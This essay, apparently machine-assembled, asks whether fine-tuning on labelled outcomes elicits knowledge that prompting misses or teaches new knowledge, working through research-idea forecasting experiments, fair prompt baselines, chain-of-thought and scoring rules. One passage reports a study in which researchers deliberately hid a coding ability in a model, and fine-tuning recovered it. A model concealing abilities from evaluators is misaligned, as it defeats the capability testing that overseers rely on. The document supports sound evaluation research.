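# Whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge that prompting fails to elicit from language models

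## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

People usually test what a large language model can do by prompting it, but a model that fails when prompted sometimes succeeds after a short round of further training. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 descriptions of two AI research ideas and asked which had done better in experiments. With the best of ten prompts, the model was right 51.9% of the time, close to chance. After training on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, it was right on 77% of new ones.

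GPT-4.1 may already have carried information about which ideas work, but the questions failed to bring it out. Alternatively, the 6,000 results may have supplied that information. Researchers call information latent knowledge when a model's weights or internal states carry it but its ordinary answers do not show it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability, whereas teaching a model an ability it lacks takes more information. Someone who tests a model for a dangerous skill and sees it fail would therefore like to know whether the skill is latent or missing.

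### Prompts, weights and training

A language model is built around a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To produce an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Pretraining, the long first stage of a model's development, adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable across a huge body of text.

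Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights. A zero-shot prompt asks a question without giving any solved examples, while a few-shot prompt gives some first. A prompt can also ask for chain-of-thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that the transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network. Each written step gives the model another pass, so a model that fails when it must answer in one word may succeed when it can write out its reasoning first.

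Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does change the weights. In the research-idea case, a training example has an input $x$, the research goal with the two descriptions, and a target $y$, which can be a single letter for the idea that won. A record of this kind, of how something turned out, is a labelled outcome. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

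The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1, so it is largest when the model is confident in a wrong label.

The sum includes only the label because the training program masks the input tokens, leaving them out of the loss. The model still processes the two descriptions, but training adjusts the weights only to make the correct letter more probable. Without the mask, the same run would also train the model to predict the wording of the descriptions, and so to write research ideas.

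The target is only a letter, with no reason attached. The formula is the same wherever the letters come from. Li and Liu (2026) make this point in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, against the common view that SFT is "only imitation". The targets may be answers that the model would often have given anyway, or they may carry information that it never had. The use of SFT alone does not show which.

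### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is a model's score after fine-tuning minus its best score under prompting, on the same held-out items (items that played no part in the training):

$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{tuned}} - \max_{p \in P} S_{\text{base}}(p)$$

Here $S$ is the score, such as the percentage of correct answers, and $P$ is the set of prompts the researchers tried. The second term comes from the base control, which is the model before fine-tuning.

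On 200 held-out pairs of ideas, for example, the base model might get 98 right with a zero-shot prompt, 104 with a few-shot prompt and 101 with chain-of-thought, while the fine-tuned model gets 150. The fine-tuned model's score is 75% and the best prompted score is 52%, so the gap is 23 percentage points. Comparing with the zero-shot prompt alone would give a gap of 26 points, but the few-shot prompt recovers three of those without any training. If a colleague then found a fourth prompt with which the base model got 130 right, the gap would fall to 10 points, although neither model had changed. The gap is always relative to the prompts in $P$, and a less thorough search for prompts can make it larger.

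### Elicited, taught or a shortcut

A gap of 23 points, even an honest one, has three possible explanations.

The training may have elicited knowledge the model already had. GPT-4.1's pretraining text presumably included many research papers, so its weights might encode fairly well which kinds of method tend to outperform others, even if its answers depend on something else, such as how novel an idea sounds. A short training run would then only have to make the answers depend on that knowledge instead.

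The labels may instead have taught the model predictive information it did not have. For example, the 6,000 results may show that some family of methods usually loses to simple baselines, which may not have been clear from anything in the pretraining text.

The model may instead have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the task is meant to test. For example, if researchers describe their own methods at greater length than their competitors', the method with the longer description will usually win, and a model that picks the longer one will look like a good judge of research. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues traced much of its success to crude rules, such as treating heavy overlap in wording as a sign that the conclusion follows.

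A single fine-tuning run can combine elicitation, teaching and shortcuts. Suppose the base model already represents whether an idea needs extra data and whether it adds a new training stage, and the labels show how much each of these counts towards winning. Strictly speaking, the weighting is taught, because it is predictive information that the model lacked. But it may be very little information, so calling the result simply "elicited" or "taught" would be too crude. A shortcut could also add a few points to the score.

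Researchers often describe fine-tuning as eliciting an ability or teaching one without a test that would justify the choice. Wen and colleagues credit their gain to "capability elicitation", in a paragraph headed by the finding that models "can learn" the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar experiment and concludes that models "can be taught" to do it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes such experiments as ones that "unlock or enhance" latent abilities, which further blurs the distinction. Scores alone cannot settle the question because, as Donoway and colleagues observe, a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical zero-shot results, and in both cases accuracy can rise as the training data grow.

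### Competence and performance

Researchers who study the human mind face a version of this problem. Since Noam Chomsky's work in 1965, they have distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Performance can understate competence, as when a student who knows the material freezes in an exam, or overstate it, as when a student cheats.

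Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, so the distinction need not be limited to creatures that know things in the way humans do. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that when researchers apply the distinction to language models, it is almost always to explain away successes rather than failures.

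A model can fail a test even when it has the knowledge being tested. Hu and Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and had it reply 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the replies, presumably because judging sentences on request is a separate skill from tracking agreement between subject and verb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from false-belief tests, which ask what a person will do when they are mistaken about the facts. A model that cannot reply in the required format may still give the right continuation a higher probability.

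A second case in Millière and Rathkopf bears more directly on fine-tuning. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network learned a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier kept interfering with its results on new sums until further training removed them. So in at least one well-understood network, extra training raised the score by removing an obstacle to a method the network had already learned.

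The definition of competence is too loose about what counts as "ideal conditions". If they may include another month of training, nearly every model is competent at nearly everything. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, are more careful about what may vary. They identify a model with its architecture and weights, and count the prompt and the rest of the machinery around the model as background conditions. They suggest that most practitioners work with a simple view, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least some background conditions.

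They think this view is too generous, and they give a good counterexample. A model prompted with "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" outputs 57, which is correct, but it has not added anything. They therefore add a condition. On their account, a model has a capability if, in some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call this "trying", but do not mean that the model has intentions. One way to check for it is to alter the input and see whether the output changes when the alteration matters to the task, and only then. If 23 is replaced with 24 in the example, the output is still 57, so the model was not adding. With research ideas, rewording the same two descriptions should not change the verdict, but changing what one of the methods does should at least sometimes reverse it.

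Harding and Sharadin accept that no behavioural test can fully settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

### Four things "the model contains it" can mean

Someone who claims that a model already contained the distinction between ideas that work and ideas that fail could mean any of the following:

- Some prompt brings the distinction out.
- A simple classifier can read it from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. Such a classifier is a probe.
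- Very little training brings it out.
- The pretraining data contained what one needs to draw it.

These are different claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The claim about prompts is that some prompt exists that would make the unchanged model reliably give the right answers. One such prompt proves the claim, while any number of failed prompts can only make it unlikely. The claim also needs a limit on effort, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, so Li and Liu count only what a model can produce within a practical budget, which they call its "accessible support". Few-shot prompts are an awkward case. Harding and Sharadin treat the solved examples partly as a way of specifying which task the model should attempt. That seems right for three examples, but three hundred labelled outcomes in a prompt could carry as much new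 information as three hundred in a training set.

If a probe can read the distinction, the information is present inside the model in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it when it answers. The probe also learns from labels, so some of the distinction may come from the probe rather than the model. Still, internal measures can show more competence than a model's answers do, as *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) reports for tests of grammar and word concepts. Instruction tuning, which is training on examples of following requests, improved the answers and left the internal measures almost unchanged, as we would expect if it elicited competence the models already had. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) instead locates competence in the probabilities a model gives to whole strings of text,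 which one can measure without a probe and without asking the model anything.

The claim about pretraining data is the weakest of the four, since it doesn't show what the weights retained or in what form. For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, wrote biographies with their birthdays, birth cities and subjects of study, and pretrained models on them. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about some of the people and tested them on the others. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023) reports that the fine-tuned model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly on average when each biography had appeared in a single wording, but over 96.6% when each had appeared in five wordings with the sentences shuffled. Since the facts were in the pretraining data both times, a failed attempt at fine-tuning is poor evidence that the information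 was missing from the pretraining data.

The claim about data is even looser for forecasts, because old papers cannot contain the result of a new experiment. At most, they contain premises from which a very good reader could have worked out the likely result, and having those premises is very different from having drawn the conclusion.

The remaining claim, that very little training is enough, is the one a fine-tuning experiment tests most directly. It implies that the model's weights were already close to weights that do the task. It can be true even when prompts fail. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers deliberately hid a code-writing ability in a model, and fine-tuning recovered it when prompting could not. METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a similar idea in its guidelines for testers. It calls a failure "spurious" if a small amount of training data, better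 software around the model or a bug fix would remove it and the fix would carry over to other tasks. Refusals on ethical grounds are one example. Failures with no obvious fix, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, count as "real". METR says these categories are informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment.

Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning produces a second model, because tuning a model does not differ in kind from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. On this view, the tuned model's success is only indirect evidence about the original. They allow that it is evidence when the tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, and they suggest that the amount of computation required could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

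Learning a task from little training does not prove that a model already knew it, because some things are easy to teach. A model could learn the rule "the longer description wins" from a handful of examples, even if it had never used length before. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain how a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about which rule governs the data, and they propose measuring in bits how much information the labels contributed. Besides counting examples or training steps, one needs some reason to think that a model starting from nothing could not have learned the distinction just as quickly.

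## Establishing that prompting has failed

The elicitation gap depends on which prompts researchers try, so they should test prompting thoroughly before crediting any gain to training. A single plain question omits information that a better prompt would supply, such as what the labels mean or how common each one is. For a fair comparison, researchers should also give prompting the same labelled items as fine-tuning. They can use the labels to choose between prompts, to provide solved examples in the prompt, or to convert the model's raw outputs into grades, all without changing the weights.

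Published comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning have often been unfair. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies that tested the two methods on different models, gave them different numbers of examples, or used scores that do not mean the same thing for both.

### Choosing the prompts

Choosing the best prompt by its test score overstates its accuracy. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 50% and the test has 200 items, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The highest of the ten scores would then be about 55% on average if the prompts' errors were independent, though the real inflation is smaller because all ten face the same items and share some errors. Picking the prompt on a separate validation set and running only that one on the test items avoids this problem. Fine-tuning choices,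 such as the learning rate and when to stop, should also be made on the validation set. Otherwise, chance inflates the score more for whichever method had more versions to choose from.

Rewording the instructions may not help much. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tried several prompting strategies and generally found only slight differences. Adding solved examples can help far more. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, had models rate the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a five-grade scale, with 0 to 50 examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B's F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) rose from 63.8 without examples to 84.3 with the best number of examples. Picking the best of several results may account for a little of that gain, but hardly for 20 points. On film reviews that were simply positive or negative, the same model went from 97.8 to 98.4.

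The difference probably arises because the line between "positive" and "strongly positive" is a convention. A few examples show the model where the line is, and it needn't learn anything new about language or products. Researchers who skipped the examples and went straight to fine-tuning would count those 20 points as part of the gap.

Scores can also depend on which examples go into the prompt, so it is worth drawing several sets at random. The number of examples should rise into the hundreds if the model accepts prompts that long.

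### Direct answers and chain-of-thought

Each of these prompts can ask for the answer straight away or for reasoning first, which is called chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of the two approaches from 110 papers and ran their own on 20 datasets with 14 models. They found that chain-of-thought helps mainly on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. In the published results, it added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

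To explain this, Sprague and colleagues split a problem into planning and execution. In a word problem, planning means turning the story into equations, and execution means solving them. When a model wrote out a plan and then had to answer immediately, it often did little better than when it answered directly. Most of the improvement came when it also worked through the plan in writing, and having a program such as a Python interpreter execute the plan usually worked better still. The written steps keep track of intermediate results, which are common in arithmetic but rare in judgments such as which of two reviews is warmer.

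Chain-of-thought makes models worse at some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks among those that psychologists had found people do worse when they think aloud. In one task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and must say whether a new string follows them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% with chain-of-thought, where guessing would give 50%. Most other models lost less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing. The largest drop in the study, 36.3 points, is weaker evidence because it compares o1-preview, which always reasons, with a different model, GPT-4o. Chain-of-thought did no consistent harm on three of the six tasks.

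Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, studied a wider class of tasks in which a model must work out a rule from examples in the prompt. Across 16 models and nine datasets, direct answers beat chain-of-thought by 5.1 points on average. The advantage grew with the number of examples on the two datasets where that number could vary. One cause is that models are bad at stating the rule, so their reasoning often starts from a wrong one. The other is that the reasoning separates the examples from the answer. When Zheng and colleagues moved the reasoning in front of the examples, accuracy rose substantially, though it stayed below that of direct answers. An elicitation prompt full of labelled outcomes also requires the model to find a pattern in examples, so adding chain-of-thought may lower its score, even though the combination sounds like the most generous baseline.

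By contrast, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helps models recall facts, even for simple questions that mostly need no working out. The researchers compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Much of the rest came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning, which made the right answer easier to reach.

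In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) show that a tester who allows only direct answers can mistake many stored facts for missing ones. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. A model may be able to say where a band first played but not which band first played there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known.

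Results are mixed for other kinds of judgement. Huang and Wang found that reasoning usually helped models choose among 27 emotions but failed to help in 8 of 14 comparisons on the five-grade reviews. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset about schoolwork, the reasoning version of a model was 7.7 points worse at predicting which wrong answer students would choose most often, but 3.4 points better at a more abstract judgement about the questions. Results for newer models are also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that reasoning makes Qwen3.6-27B worse at some tasks about the characters in a string, but makes almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on several of them.

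When a model predicts how a research project turned out, reasoning in writing before it answers could help or hurt. Recalling relevant facts should help, but trying to put a hard-to-state pattern into words may hurt. Testers have to run the prompt with and without written reasoning and use the version that does better on the validation set.

### Reading preferences, not only answers

A sampled answer discards much of what the model computed. Suppose a model grades papers from 1 to 4, and gives those grades probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60 for paper A, and 0.01, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.80 for paper B. The most probable grade is 4 for both, but the expected grade (the sum of each grade times its probability) is 3.35 for A and 3.74 for B. Only the probabilities show that the model ranks B higher.

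Researchers can get a classification from a language model by picking a word or symbol for each label and comparing the probabilities the model gives to those alone. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, used this method while fine-tuning RoBERTa, an early language model. They compared it with the usual approach at the time, attaching a new output layer that starts with no information about the task. Wording the task as a question was worth hundreds of extra labelled examples on most of their datasets, and about 3,500 on one. So labelled examples may partly serve to tell the model what the task is, which a prompt can do without them.

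When a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, testers can sample the answer many times and count how often each label comes up. Counting also suits chain-of-thought, because the written reasoning usually determines the answer before the model outputs the label. Gekhman and colleagues instead counted a question as answerable if any of up to 100 samples was right. That rule makes sense for open questions with thousands of possible wrong answers, but it would be useless with two options, since ten random guesses would include the right answer 99.9% of the time.

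Testers should also ask the model which of two items is better. A comparison does not require it to know where one grade ends and the next begins. It does introduce a new problem, which is that models may favour whichever option comes first. Asking in both orders gets round this. Let $\ell_{XY}$ be the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the model picks the first option when X comes first, and $\ell_{YX}$ the same when Y comes first. If $d$ is the model's real preference for X and $b$ is its bias towards the first position, then

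$$\ell_{XY} = b + d, \qquad \ell_{YX} = b - d, \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_{XY} - \ell_{YX}).$$

For example, the model might pick the first option with probability 0.90 when that option is X and 0.70 when it is Y. Its most probable answer is "the first one" both times, which looks like pure bias. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85, so $d$ is about 0.67, which corresponds to a 66% preference for X. This calculation assumes that the bias is equally strong in both orders, which will be only roughly true.

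Calderon and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question eight times, placing the correct answer in each of the four positions twice. Shuffling the options once per question is a weaker precaution. It prevents a position bias from systematically helping or hurting the model, but the bias still adds errors on individual items.

### Right ranking, wrong grades

A model can rank items well and still score no better than chance on grades if it puts the boundaries between grades in the wrong places. A small calculation shows how much misplaced boundaries can lower the model's score.

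Take four equally common grades. For each item the model computes a score, which is the mean for the item's true grade plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The four means are $\delta$ apart. Accuracy is highest when the thresholds between grades lie halfway between neighbouring means. An item in the lowest grade then gets the right label if its noise is below $\delta/2$, which has probability $\Phi(\delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The highest grade works the same way in reverse. An item in a middle grade can go wrong in both directions, so its probability of a correct label is $2\Phi(\delta/2) - 1$. The average over the four grades is

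$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{2\Phi(\delta/2) + 2\,[2\Phi(\delta/2) - 1]}{4} = \frac{3\Phi(\delta/2) - 1}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, $\Phi(0.5)$ is 0.691 and the accuracy is about 54%.

Now let the same model compare two items whose grades are $k$ steps apart. The difference between their scores has mean $k\delta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, because both scores are noisy, so the model puts them in the right order with probability $\Phi(k\delta/\sqrt{2})$. For $\delta = 1$ that is 76% for grades one step apart, 92% for two and 98% for three. Among pairs with different grades, half are one step apart, a third are two and a sixth are three:

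$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.760) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.921) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.983) \approx 0.85.$$

One model, with the same information about every item, scores 54% at grading items and 85% at comparing them. An elicitation gap is therefore meaningful only if the two scores that define it use the same measure.

If the model is too generous, with all three thresholds too low by $s$, four-way accuracy becomes $\tfrac{1}{4}\{3[\Phi(0.5 - s) + \Phi(0.5 + s)] - 2\}$. Comparison accuracy does not change because comparisons don't use the thresholds.

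| Thresholds too low by | Four-way accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 85% |
| 1 grade | 43% | 85% |
| 2 grades | 30% | 85% |
| so much that every item gets the top grade | 25% | 85% |

If fine-tuning raises the model in the bottom row to 54%, the 29-point gain may consist of three corrected thresholds, even though it looks like a new skill.

A few labelled items can correct misplaced thresholds without any training. If the thresholds are all shifted by the same amount and their spacing is known, each labelled item gives an estimate of the shift with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 20 items reduces that to 0.22, and a remaining error of that size lowers accuracy by less than one point. Thresholds that are off by different amounts would take more items. If researchers know that the four grades are equally common, they don't need labels for individual items. They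 can rank a large batch by score and cut the list into quarters, which also gives about 54% accuracy in this example. Both methods need a score for each item, either an expected grade or a ranking built from comparisons, because a list of identical grades gives no way to separate the items. Strictly speaking, this isn't prompting, because the correction comes after the model has answered. But it doesn't change the weights, so any accuracy it recovers did not require training.

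In real results, too, ranking can improve while accuracy barely changes. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted how individual people had answered survey questions, turning on reasoning changed accuracy by at most two points. But in one setting it raised the correlation between Qwen 3's predictions and the real answers from 0.504 to 0.590, an improvement that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

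### Larger models and longer prompts

How much fine-tuning adds to a good prompt depends on the size of the model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on correct labels across seven language tasks, using OpenAI models that ranged from very small to GPT-4. Prompting did poorly at most sizes, with or without examples, but improved sharply in the largest models, where a prompt with five examples rivalled fine-tuning on many of the tasks. A large gap between prompting and fine-tuning in a small model is therefore weak evidence of a similar gap in a large one.

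Burns and colleagues suspected that their tasks favored prompting over fine-tuning, because similar questions had probably appeared in the pretraining data, for instance on internet forums. They had not tested this. Results from Maltese, a language with little text online, are consistent with their suspicion. *MELABenchv1* (2025) found that small fine-tuned models did much better than prompted large ones on most tasks, even after adding one example to the prompt narrowed the gap. People rarely describe two research plans and then report which one did better, so prompting may also lag behind fine-tuning at predicting research outcomes.

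In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) gave models syllogisms with two premises and nine possible conclusions, one of which was "Nothing follows". Putting five examples in the prompt did not help Llama 3 8B, a small model, recognize when nothing followed, even when all five had the same logical form as the question and therefore the same answer. Fine-tuning on syllogisms made of nonsense words brought the model close to perfect accuracy.

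That looks like strong evidence that prompting had failed, but one alternative is untested. The model may have distinguished premises that support a conclusion from premises that don't all along, but never given "Nothing follows" enough probability to choose it. Comparing the probability of that option across the two kinds of premises would settle the question.

Many current models accept prompts long enough for hundreds of examples, so researchers can put much of a training set into the prompt, but the results have been disappointing. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), a prompt with three examples did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse, and prompting accuracy fell sharply beyond about 900 examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested predictions from tables of data. Going from 8 to 512 examples improved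 GPT-5-mini by only about 4.7% and o3-mini by 1.8%, and o3-mini declined between 64 and 512. A model with extra pretraining for this kind of task improved by more than 15% over the full range, so the additional examples evidently contained useful information that the ordinary models failed to extract.

If fine-tuning on 500 labels beats a many-shot prompt containing the same 500, the labels may still have taught the model something it could not learn by reading them. A result with three examples is more informative, because so few can do little more than specify the task. It is therefore best to give both methods the same examples and plot their scores as the number grows from a handful to the full set. If the prompt catches up with fine-tuning after a few examples, that suggests the model mostly needed to know what was being asked.

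## Fine-tuning on labelled outcomes

After testing prompting fairly, researchers train the model on cases with known outcomes and test it on new ones. Wen and colleagues' experiment on research ideas is worth examining in detail because they explain most of their choices, and their choice of scoring rule changes what their main numbers mean.

### Building the training set

Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract ideas and results from papers at AI conferences. They paired two ideas only if the same paper had tested both, because results from different papers may come from different experimental set-ups. The winner of a pair was the idea that did better on most benchmarks (standard tests) in that paper. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. The model was then given a summary of each idea without the results.

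This automatic extraction makes mistakes, such as treating a measure as "higher is better" when lower is better. Student annotators corrected the 1,585 test pairs and then checked each other's work in four rounds. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over those rounds. Nobody checked the 6,000 training pairs, so perhaps a tenth or more of them are labelled with the wrong winner, which makes them less useful for training than their number suggests.

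The training and test pairs are split by date. GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff is June 1, 2024, and every test pair contains at least one idea published after that date, so neither the pretraining text nor the training labels can contain the result of the comparison. The system also searched for related papers before answering, and the researchers limited that search to papers from before the cutoff. With a random split, a training label might reveal that a method beats its rivals, and the same method might then appear in a test pair.

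The untuned control has to get everything the tuned model gets except the training. On 600 test pairs, the search tool alone raised untuned GPT-4.1's score from 42.0% to 53.0% when the model received summaries of whole papers. If only the tuned model had used the search tool, those 11 points would have looked like an effect of training.

Researchers who fine-tune open models often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the tuned model uses

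$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and the rank $r$ is small. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 8$, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% of the matrix. It is tempting to conclude that so small a change can only bring out what was already there. But a model has many such matrices, and together the additions have ample room for what 6,000 one-letter answers could teach.

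### Labels with or without reasoning

Bare labels suit an elicitation test because they carry little information. A written explanation can contain facts about the field, and if a stronger model wrote it, training on it transfers some of that model's knowledge.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on bare labels also worked far better than training on chains of thought. They had GPT-4.1 write several chains of thought for each training pair, discarded those that reached the wrong verdict, and trained on one of the rest.

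| GPT-4.1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.4% |
| Trained on bare labels | 77.0% |
| Trained on its own filtered reasoning, picked at random | 48.0% |
| Trained on its own filtered reasoning, picked by a model | 47.8% |

The 51.9% in their text is for the best of ten prompts. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound because GPT-4.1 was so bad at the task. The filter would not have helped much with that, since worthless reasoning about two options still leads to the right verdict about half the time. The training loss may also have contributed, because when the target is a few hundred tokens of argument followed by one letter, most of the loss comes from the wording of the argument.

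*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Training on labels alone, from 10,619 pairs, brought the model to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 prompted to reason at length. Training on explanations extracted from the original papers brought it only to 37.5%, but only 170 pairs had such explanations, which put this method at a disadvantage. Training on GPT-5's explanations for 1,369 pairs, all with the correct verdict, left it at 25.5%, about where it had started.

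Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes free-form reasoning and receives a reward when its verdict is right, reached 72.7%. During that run the model stopped reasoning and its outputs shrank to nine tokens, but its rewards recovered to their earlier level, so it did not need written arguments to use what it had learned from the outcomes.

### What a score of 51.9% means

Wen and colleagues describe untrained models, which score 51.9% at choosing between two ideas, as "no better than random guessing". They show the model each pair twice, once in each order, and count it as correct only if the model picks the winner both times. Random guessing would therefore score 50% only if the model stuck with the same guess in both orders. Guessing independently each time would score 25% (½ × ½), and always picking the first idea would score zero.

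Let $c$ be the share of pairs on which the model picks the same idea in both orders, and $a$ its accuracy on those pairs. Then

$$\text{score} = c \times a.$$

On the remaining pairs the model picks the same position twice, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its ordinary accuracy, averaged over both orders, is therefore the score plus $(1 - c)/2$. A score of 51.9% could come from any of these models:

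| Consistent answers | Accuracy among them | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 52% |
| 90% | 58% | 57% |
| 80% | 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 74% | 67% |
| 60% | 87% | 72% |

Only the model in the top row is guessing. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the answers were consistent, so it is unclear from their paper which row describes GPT-4.1.

Some of their other numbers suggest it was not the top one. Without the search tool, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% on 600 pairs, about four standard errors below 50%. There are two possible explanations, and neither is random guessing. If at least half of its consistent answers were right, then at least 16% of its answers must have been inconsistent. Otherwise, it tended to pick the losing ideas, which is possible because they found that giving it only the abstracts of related papers biased it towards older ideas, and newer ideas usually win.

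The rule also affects the size of the gain. Suppose GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of pairs before training and 95% after. Its ordinary accuracy would then have risen from 62% to 79.5%, a gain of about 18 points instead of the published 25. The rest would come from the model no longer favouring one position, which is unrelated to research.

One can put bounds on this effect for Qwen3-8B. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses the same scoring rule and puts chance at 25%. The researchers also ran their models on Wen and colleagues' test set, where untuned Qwen3-8B scored 2.7% when it answered directly. A model can hardly score that low unless it picks the same position almost every time, which would make its ordinary accuracy about 50%. Training on bare labels raised the score to 63.4%, which implies an ordinary accuracy between 63%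 and 82%. The 61-point gain under the strict rule therefore corresponds to a gain of 12 to 32 points in ordinary accuracy. The training set included every pair in both orders, with the label switched, which directly discourages a preference for one position. On the researchers' own test set, the trained models were consistent more than 85% of the time.

Counting a pair only when both answers agree is a reasonable way to judge a tool that people will rely on, but a poor way to measure what a model knew before training. Researchers could instead average the model's log-odds over the two orders, as in the calculation for position bias above, and take the idea with the higher average. The model in that example favoured the first option in both orders, so the strict rule would count the pair as a failure, while the averaged log-odds show a preference for X. With averaging, chance would be 50%,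 so a score of 51.9% would be slightly above chance.

### A weaker model for comparison

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on the same 6,000 pairs, and its score rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They conclude that the data probably contain no trivial shortcut, since a fairly capable model would have found it. They also conclude that GPT-4.1's result probably depends on its stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge, because GPT-3.5-turbo's pretraining data end in September 2021.

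The first conclusion seems right, but it only covers shortcuts simple enough for GPT-3.5-turbo to learn. A more capable model might be needed to learn a subtler one, such as how summaries describe a paper's own method compared with competing methods.

The second result would be good evidence for elicitation if we could separate a model's knowledge from its reasoning ability. If the labels taught everything, a model whose pretraining data didn't cover recent methods should learn nearly as much from them as one whose data did. But GPT-3.5-turbo is also older and weaker, and its pretraining covered less overall, and a weak model may be slow to learn from labels. Among 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B reached 63.4% on the same test set after training on other pairs, while the somewhat older Llama 3.1 8B reached only 41.9%. Size alone therefore doesn't determine accuracy, and recent knowledge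 may matter, but these two models differ in many ways besides age. A cleaner comparison would use two equally able models whose pretraining data end at different dates.

Wen and colleagues report results only for training on all 6,000 pairs. Training on 100, 500 and 2,000 pairs as well would show whether a small number of pairs produces most of the gain, which would be likely if fine-tuning mainly teaches the model which of its existing distinctions to use.

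### Experts, stress tests and unpublished ideas

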